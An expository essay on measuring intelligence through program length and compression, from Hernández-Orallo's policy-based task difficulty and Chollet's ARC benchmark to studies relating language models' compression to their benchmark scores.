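In the C-test the task and the solution were the same thing, since the program that prints a series also gives its next letter. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, pointed out that this stops being true when the subject has to act. A very complicated environment may have a very simple solution. He therefore proposed to measure the difficulty of a task by its simplest acceptable policy, where a policy is a program for acting and an acceptable one has an expected score above a chosen threshold. If the policy's running time counts as well as its length, the definition is:

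difficulty(μ) = the minimum of L(π) + log₂ S(π, μ) over all acceptable policies π

Here μ is the task, L(π) is the length of the policy in bits, and S(π, μ) is the expected number of computational steps the policy takes on the task.

An irregular maze without loops, on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, has 19,800 places where a wall may stand between two neighbouring cells. A plain list of the walls therefore takes 19,800 bits, and the irregular layout leaves little room to shorten it. But a walker who always follows the right-hand wall will reach the exit, using each of the 9,999 passages at most twice and so making fewer than 20,000 moves. If this policy takes 30 bits to write and one computational step per move, the steps add about 14 bits. The difficulty is then at most about 44 bits, although the description of the task runs to many thousands of bits.

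The sum also measures the effort of a search. There are about 2^30 programs of 30 bits, and running each for 20,000 steps takes about 2^44 steps. In *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty* (2017), the eighth chapter of the book, Hernández-Orallo describes difficulty this way, as the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find the simplest acceptable policy.

Under Legg and Hutter's weights, the maze would have almost no effect on an agent's score because its description is so long. Hernández-Orallo would instead give hard problems at least as much weight as easy ones. On his scale, a task that every agent passes has minimal difficulty and one that no agent can pass has infinite difficulty, so an examiner can leave out both and use the tasks in between. He regards his approach as the proper extension of the C-test to tasks that involve acting, and he disputes the view that Legg and Hutter's measure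 is.

The calculation requires a lot of computing power. Shane Legg and Joel Veness, who built a practical approximation of Legg and Hutter's measure, noted that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test had required running more than two trillion programs. Hernández-Orallo answers that an examiner does this work once, before the test, and that psychologists also spend most of their effort preparing good questions. This reply is fair for small tasks, but the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit, and the most interesting policies are long. He concedes that the choice of tasks at a given difficulty still depends on the reference machine.

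Difficulty also depends on the pass mark, as another of his examples shows. Animal researchers have asked dolphins, sea lions and many other species to choose the panel with fewer dots. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, describes a program that does this without counting. It samples random points on each panel and picks the panel where fewer points land on a dot. It scores about 0.87 with 100 points per panel, about 0.75 with 10 points, and 0.575 with a single point, while guessing would score 0.5. Many studies accept 80 per cent as success, so a subject can pass without being able to count. If the examiner requires a perfect score, the program fails and the simplest acceptable policy is longer.

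Dowe and Hajek had asked for an upper limit on the size of the representation, but policy-based difficulty gives a lower limit. Hernández-Orallo proves that, when difficulty counts length alone, no policy can be acceptable for a task whose difficulty exceeds the policy's own length. Passing a task of difficulty 50 therefore shows that the subject's program has at least 50 bits, but not that it is concise, because a needlessly long program could pass the same task.

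### From a score to a profile

Hernández-Orallo (2017) brought these ideas together in *The Measure of All Minds*, which also surveys the testing of people, animals and AI. Its third part, chapters 7 to 11, builds on algorithmic information theory. In the chapter "Intelligence and Algorithmic Information Theory", he starts by generating exercises very similar to those in IQ tests, as the C-test did. He then turns to difficulty in the next chapter.

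In chapter 9, *From Tasks to Tests*, he plots a subject's success against difficulty and warns that reducing the results to one number loses much of the information. Suppose one agent passes every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it, while another passes half the tasks at each level up to 10. If each level counts equally, both score 5, but only the first can be relied on for easy tasks. The curve also helps an examiner choose questions, since those a subject is certain to pass or fail reveal little.

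The next problem is how to group tasks into abilities. Psychologists group them by correlation, which again requires a population. In *The Arrangement of Abilities*, Hernández-Orallo instead compares the acceptable policies of different tasks. One of his measures is information distance, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that can turn either of two objects into the other. Two tasks are close if a small change can turn a solution to one into a solution to the other.

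This arranges tasks independently of who takes them, but a real subject's performance may not match the arrangement. Two tasks may have similar shortest solutions while a particular machine solves them with unrelated code, and its success at one would then be weak evidence about how it would do at the other. Hernández-Orallo wants to measure abilities because results on single tasks do not predict behaviour elsewhere. Testing whether his arrangement predicts any better requires results from actual subjects.

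Chapter 11, *General Intelligence*, discusses whether a universal g factor exists and what would make it stronger. The 2012 argument suggests that a g factor need not exist across all possible machines, because a programmer can produce any pattern of successes and failures. One could still appear among machines that have limited resources or that learn their skills instead of being programmed with them. According to Bayesian Investor's review of *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), Hernández-Orallo conjectures that g grows stronger as minds in general become more intelligent. Psychologists have proposed the opposite for people, a pattern called Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

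He later separated generality from capability, which the phrase "general intelligence" combines. In his notes *I.G.* (2018), he defines the generality of an individual from its curve. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, distinguish generality from capability without using a population. Generality means succeeding on all tasks up to some level of difficulty. Of the two agents that score 5, the one that passes everything up to that level is more general.

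### What the book owes to Dowe

The book draws most clearly on work that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo did together. A section of chapter 6 has almost the same title as their 2012 paper on IQ tests, and chapter 16, on universal tests, covers interfaces, resolution and adaptation, as their 2013 paper does. The C-test, which has its own section in chapter 7, was Hernández-Orallo's, and he published it with N. Minaya-Collado in 1998. *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, a 2012 paper by Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues including Dowe, states that the C-test arose "independently and near-simultaneously" with Dowe and Hajek's proposal. Hernández-Orallo developed policy-based difficulty in notes that he wrote alone. In an endorsement printed by the book's publisher, Dowe calls universal psychometrics and the Darwin-Wallace distribution Hernández-Orallo's notions, although Dowe had co-written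 the papers that introduced them.

Neither man equated intelligence with compression. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues write that a connection between the two does not justify defining intelligence as the ability to compress. According to Bayesian Investor's review, Hernández-Orallo says in the book that compression is similar to intelligence but an inadequate measure of it, because some algorithms are better than people at lossless file compression but are not more intelligent. The reviewer finds this unconvincing, since people seldom try to preserve every detail and are better at keeping the gist.

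That is a good objection to comparing people with file compressors. But even if the example works, it shows only that skill at compression is not sufficient for intelligence, and Dowe, in his narrower claim about inductive inference, does not say that it is.

### Reviewers and a later verdict

The publisher quotes favourable reviews of the book. Stephen Cave, in the *Financial Times*, called it an important step towards a less human-centred view of intelligence. Detterman, whose challenge Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had turned down, called it a necessary first step in uniting research on human and artificial intelligence.

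Bayesian Investor was more critical, and wondered for nearly 200 pages whether the book would reach anything important. The reviewer thought its survey of earlier research did not pick out the valuable parts well. The C-test then seemed to the reviewer like a major improvement on ordinary IQ tests, until Hernández-Orallo explained that it was too narrow and that the Perl program could handle such questions. The reviewer also thought Hernández-Orallo kept to what he could treat rigorously, even when that meant leaving more important problems aside.

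In discussing how quickly AI might improve itself, the same reviewer writes that at least one part of intelligence needs exponentially growing resources for steady gains. This follows from the scale, on which each extra point of difficulty doubles the search, but it assumes a search that tries programs blindly. Hernández-Orallo notes that a policy that learns from earlier attempts can do better, so the result does not settle how fast a learning system could improve. The reviewer also considers the result too narrow to be conclusive.

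Hernández-Orallo later conceded some of this. In *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo* (Hernández-Orallo and Steffen, 2025), he says that the book does not define intelligence, mostly shows what doesn't work, and has more open questions than answers. He now prefers the word "cognition", which can be used without assuming that the system under test is intelligent. He still defends a universal scale of difficulty, though he says difficulty is partly subjective. Making coffee, for example, is easy for a person and hard for a machine, but within a single task such as addition, he expects many of the same problems to be hard for different general systems.

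## Compression and general-ability benchmarks in the period of language models, 2019 to 2026

The Perl program of 2003 did well on IQ tests because its programmer had worked out in advance how to solve each type of question. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, cited it as one case of a general problem. Developers can give a machine almost any skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, so skill at a task does not show intelligence. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns.

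Hernández-Orallo commented on a draft of Chollet's paper, and Chollet recommends *The Measure of All Minds* as a survey. Chollet also cites four works that Dowe co-wrote, on the Perl program, the anytime test, IQ tests for machines and universal psychometrics. Dowe's documented influence on the paper therefore concerns testing. Chollet does not cite the 1997 proposal, and he takes his mathematics from Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin.

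### Intelligence as efficient learning

For each task, Chollet's measure is roughly:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

He averages this over tasks and possible courses of training. Priors are the part of a solution that the system contains at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training, both measured as fractions of the length of the shortest adequate solution. If that solution is 100 bits long, a system that starts with 20 of those bits and receives 30 more has a denominator of 0.5. A system that starts with 10 and receives 15 has a denominator of 0.25, so it scores twice as high, all else being equal.

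Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that remains to be written, given the system's initial state and the shortest program that was perfect in training. It is zero if that program also works on new cases. Chollet gives an example in which it fails. A learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". A very short rule, "true if above zero", fits both but fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future is "antagonistic to policy compression".

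Chollet's objection is a good one against always choosing the shortest program that fits, which MML does not do. Two true-or-false labels take two bits to send without a rule. A rule that takes more than two bits to state cannot shorten that message, so MML would not yet assert it. Chollet's argument is also about compressing behaviour, while Dowe compresses observations. Chollet imagines a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest way to get the most sweets and is badly prepared for later life. A compressed record of everything the child had seen would keep much of what that simple behaviour leaves out.

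The two sides disagree more deeply about universality. Chollet rejects the single absolute scale that he finds in universal psychometrics and in Legg and Hutter's measure. He argues that a test must specify a range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range anyone can meaningfully assess at present. He thus states openly a choice that the universal measures make implicitly through their reference machine. But his formula still uses program lengths on some fixed machine, and the formula is uncomputable.

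### The ARC puzzles

His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is based on the idea behind the formula but does not calculate it. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. The puzzles require only knowledge that infants seem to have, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

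In 2019 François Chollet wrote that machine learning could not meaningfully approach ARC. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, report that systems based on language models had scored 87.5 per cent on it by 2024. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles in a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. Both figures predate the models of 2026. The same paper warns that a benchmark built from one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class instead of general intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe came to the same view of the C-test.

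Accuracy also doesn't measure how efficiently a system solves a task. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaces the grids with interactive environments and counts the moves an agent needs to solve one it has never seen. An AI system beats the benchmark if it needs no more moves than people do, averaged over all the private environments. This brings ARC closer to the anytime test, in which subjects also had to act. But counting moves measures only the experience in Chollet's denominator, so an agent is not penalized for enormous prior knowledge.

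### Solving ARC by compression

Liao and Gu attacked the original puzzles with CompressARC, a neural network that has no training before it meets a puzzle. They start from an imaginary contest to write the shortest program that prints every puzzle with its missing answers filled in, in any way at all. The shortest program should fill them in correctly, because following the puzzle's rule takes less code than departing from it. Searching all programs is impractical, so they search a restricted family. For each puzzle, CompressARC does the following:

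1. It draws random numbers from a distribution that it can adjust.
2. The network turns these numbers into a probability for each colour in each cell, including the cells of the missing answer.
3. It adds up the bits needed to specify the random numbers and the bits needed to correct the network's output to match the known grids.
4. It adjusts the distribution and the network to reduce that total, and repeats the process 2,000 times, which takes about 20 minutes.
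5. It reads the answer from the cells that nobody gave it.

CompressARC, a neural network with 76,000 adjustable weights, solved 20 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75 per cent of the training puzzles. A standard image network also trained only on the puzzle it was solving got 0.75 per cent of the evaluation puzzles right. A brute-force search through rules had solved 40 per cent of the private puzzles, so CompressARC's score is remarkable mainly for a neural network trained on so little data.

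The result supports the link between compression and inductive inference, but CompressARC does not produce a short two-part message. Liao and Gu leave the network's weights out of the total and count only the random numbers and the corrections, which they say make up most of the program. *MADIL* (2025), which applies a two-part code to ARC, uses about 3.3 bits for each cell of an uncompressed grid. At that rate, the known grids of a typical puzzle take about 2,300 bits, while the network would take 76,000 even at one bit per weight.

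Liao and Gu also designed the network by hand, with help from the training puzzles. It treats all colours alike, does the same for rotations and reflections, and has a built-in operation for shifting things by one cell. The comparison with the image network does not separate the effect of this design from that of compression. Liao and Gu credit the principle to Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length (1978), a close relative of MML.

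### Compression and benchmark scores

Language models provide a broader argument for compression. Matthew Mahoney proposed text compression as a test of intelligence in 1999, and the Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia followed in 2006 (*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, 2026). A language model gives a probability p to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The standard technique of arithmetic coding can then store each token in about −log₂ p bits, so the better the model predicts a text, the shorter the file. According to *Know Your Limits* (2025), compressors of this kind use 0.85 bits per byte of Wikipedia text, while the common program gzip uses 2.58.

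Some researchers have gone further than Dowe. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a 2023 talk in which Jack Rae argued that compression is a synonym for intelligence. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes the idea that effective compression can give rise to intelligence as a prevailing view.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known evidence in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They measured how many bits per character 31 public models needed to compress recent web pages, computer code and mathematical papers, and compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The correlation was −0.93, so models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher, and a straight line predicted the average score to within about three percentage points. They name Hernández-Orallo's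 1998 work and Mahoney's among the sources of the idea, but not Dowe's.

The correlation depends on whether the compressed text matches the ability being tested. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. They also left one family of models out of the mathematics result because its training data probably included benchmark questions. More fundamentally, the models differed in size and training data. Larger models trained on more data tend to do better at both compression and benchmarks, so the correlation would appear even if neither improvement caused the other.

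Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the test on coding models with more programming languages and kinds of task. They first gave each model brief extra training so that badly formatted answers would not lower its score. Compression still correlated with ability (−0.956), but only after they took the logarithm of the score. On this curve, the same saving in bits raises a strong model's score by more points than a weak model's. They suggest that the earlier straight line was the end of this curve. They cite neither Dowe nor Hernández-Orallo.

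Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, came closer to holding everything else fixed. They used models that shared a design and had read the same documents in the same order, but with 85 different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Among these models, compression said little about ability:

| Benchmark | Correlation of bits per byte with score |
|---|---|
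| Grammar (BLiMP) | +0.02 |
| Simple programs (MBPP) | −0.22 |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | −0.28 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −0.30 |

Even the strongest of these explains less than a tenth of the variation in scores. The models were very similar, and their scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as scores from repeated runs of a single model would. A real relationship would be hard to see in such a narrow range, so the result does not overturn the correlation across very different models, but it does show that a small improvement in compression is poor evidence of a more able model.

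Schaeffer and Koyejo explain the gap by splitting the bits needed to encode a correct multiple-choice answer into two parts. The first part encodes that the reply is one of the listed options, and the second encodes which option it is. Accuracy depends only on the second part. For an untrained model on MMLU, a large test of knowledge, an average answer took about 135 bits, of which 95.5 were in the first part. In trained models too, changing the tokenizer mostly changed the first part.

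They also found that untrained models with different tokenizers get different compression scores. This resembles the dependence on a reference machine, since the choice of code affects the length before any learning takes place. On the MML view, a tokenizer fitted to English already contains some knowledge of English, and the bits needed to state that knowledge would count toward the total message length.

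The supposed equivalence of prediction and compression has limits. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) notes that compressors built from language models work well, while language models built from ordinary compressors predict poorly. Its main theorem matches good language models only with good compressors of a restricted kind, called "monotone".

### Paying for the weights

Bits per character measure only the second part of an MML message, the data given the theory. The receiver also needs the model. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 GB, so it cannot shorten a message that carries 1 GB of text.

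The weights matter less with more text. At 0.85 bits per byte, 20 TB of text shrinks to about 2.1 TB, and adding the weights brings the message to about 2.3 TB. With gzip, the same text would take about 6.5 TB. If these rates hold, the model gives a shorter total message than gzip once the text exceeds about 650 GB. Huang and colleagues leave out the size of the weights on the grounds that it is negligible for a large enough volume of text. Their test texts came to only about 330 million characters, so they measured prediction rather than the length of a complete message.

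The sender can also avoid sending the weights. Sender and receiver start with the same training program and untrained network. The sender encodes the first passage with that network's predictions, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their copies on the passage and use the improved network for the next one. As long as their computers do exactly the same arithmetic, the copies stay identical. The message consists of a fairly short program and the coded text, in which early passages take more bits to encode than later ones. Researchers call this prequential coding, and *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* lists it among the methods they have used to measure what neural networks learn.

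This reply removes the 140 GB, but the message no longer states a theory, which is the feature Dowe cares about most. It is therefore one-part compression. The receiver can get the trained network only by repeating the training. That work adds little even to Levin's Kt, about 83 bits for a training run of 10^25 steps. Language models are therefore good evidence that compression and prediction go together, as Solomonoff's method already implied, but weaker evidence for Dowe's claim that inductive inference needs an explicit theory.

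Two papers from 2026 return to the difference between the theory and the rest of the message. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines "epiplexity" as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and separates it from the remaining randomness. This division is close to the one in an MML message, but epiplexity includes all such structure, whether or not it helps with a particular task. *Why We Care About Understanding* examines why Kepler's compression of the planets' motions explains them while a stenographer's compression only abbreviates. A two-part message is not enough to make the difference, because shorthand also consists of a set of rules followed by a coded text.

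### Tests that ask for the program

An examiner can avoid these accounting problems by asking a model to write the theory down. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave models a sequence of numbers and asked for the shortest program that prints it. The sequences came from audio, text and DNA, and from random combinations of simple operations such as counting up, reversing and interleaving. The task resembles a C-test that requires the explanation as well as the next item, but the main text cites neither Dowe nor Hernández-Orallo.

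GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, wrote a correct program for 45 per cent of the artificial sequences. Those programs averaged 1.65 times the length of gzip's output, so even its correct answers usually failed as compression. Yoran and colleagues examined samples of correct programs from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B and found that more than 95 per cent of those for the natural data repeated the input in some form. Far stronger models have since replaced both.

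The more lasting result came from a small model trained on a million artificial examples. It solved 92.5 per cent of the new artificial sequences, with programs 0.56 times as long as gzip's output, but almost none of the natural ones. A system can therefore become excellent at compressing one kind of data without any general ability, much as the Perl program could answer IQ questions without it. The natural sequences were also a harsh test, because at only 128 bytes each they left little room for a Python program to be shorter than the data. Nobody knows how short the best program for them would be.

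In 2026 Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues published *SuperARC*, a test that also penalises mere repetition. A model receives a short binary sequence and must give a formula that reproduces it. A correct formula earns full weight if it does more than copy the sequence. Listing the positions of the ones earns a tenth, and printing the sequence earns a hundredth. A factor for how well the answer compresses the sequence then reduces each weight.

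| System | Real formula | List of positions | Printed copy | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' method | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models fail to abstract and need to be combined with symbolic methods. But the scores depend heavily on the chosen weights. Claude 3.5 was wrong four times out of five and still tied with Claude 3.7, which was right four times out of five. The method in the first row gets a perfect score by design, because it also supplies the test's measure of complexity. The language models in the table date from 2024 and 2025.

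The penalty for copying is harder to defend from Dowe's position. When a sequence has no shorter description, the best MML message repeats it in full. This is the normal case, since fewer than one binary sequence in 500 of any given length can be shortened by ten bits or more. A fair test would give full marks for recognising that there is no pattern. The language models did better on sequences of whole numbers, but Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attributed this to memory and based their main ranking on binary sequences.

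*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) proposes extending measurement in bits to whole systems of models and tools. These systems can look things up and run programs, so an examiner would have to decide which of those resources count as part of the message.

### Ability scales for language models

Hernández-Orallo had meanwhile continued to work on profiles of abilities. He and his colleagues applied this approach to language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Their 18 scales cover abilities, such as quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds, and several kinds of knowledge. They rate how much each question demands on every scale, and estimate a model's level on each scale from its results on many questions. A model at level 2 in quantitative reasoning will probably fail a question that demands level 4, however well it does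 on the benchmark as a whole.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues then train a separate program, an "assessor", to predict success on individual questions from their demands and how hard they are to guess. They report high predictive power for new questions, including ones from tasks and benchmarks the assessor has not seen. This addresses a weakness of the arrangement of abilities in *The Measure of All Minds*, which had not yet been shown to predict how real subjects would perform. Average benchmark scores give little information about which questions a model will get right.

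Written descriptions, rather than compression, now set the difficulty. To choose small but informative sets of test questions, *Scales++* (2025) has the language model GPT-4o rate each question from 0 to 5 according to these descriptions. Compression is not among the 16 scales it lists, and the closest to inductive inference is "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction".

The levels are still independent of who takes the test, which was the original attraction of calculating difficulty from program length, but they now rely on people's descriptions and a language model's judgement. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also want the abilities to be meaningful to humans, which brings them somewhat closer to Chollet's position. Their method has the advantage of working on ordinary questions, for which nobody could calculate the shortest solution.
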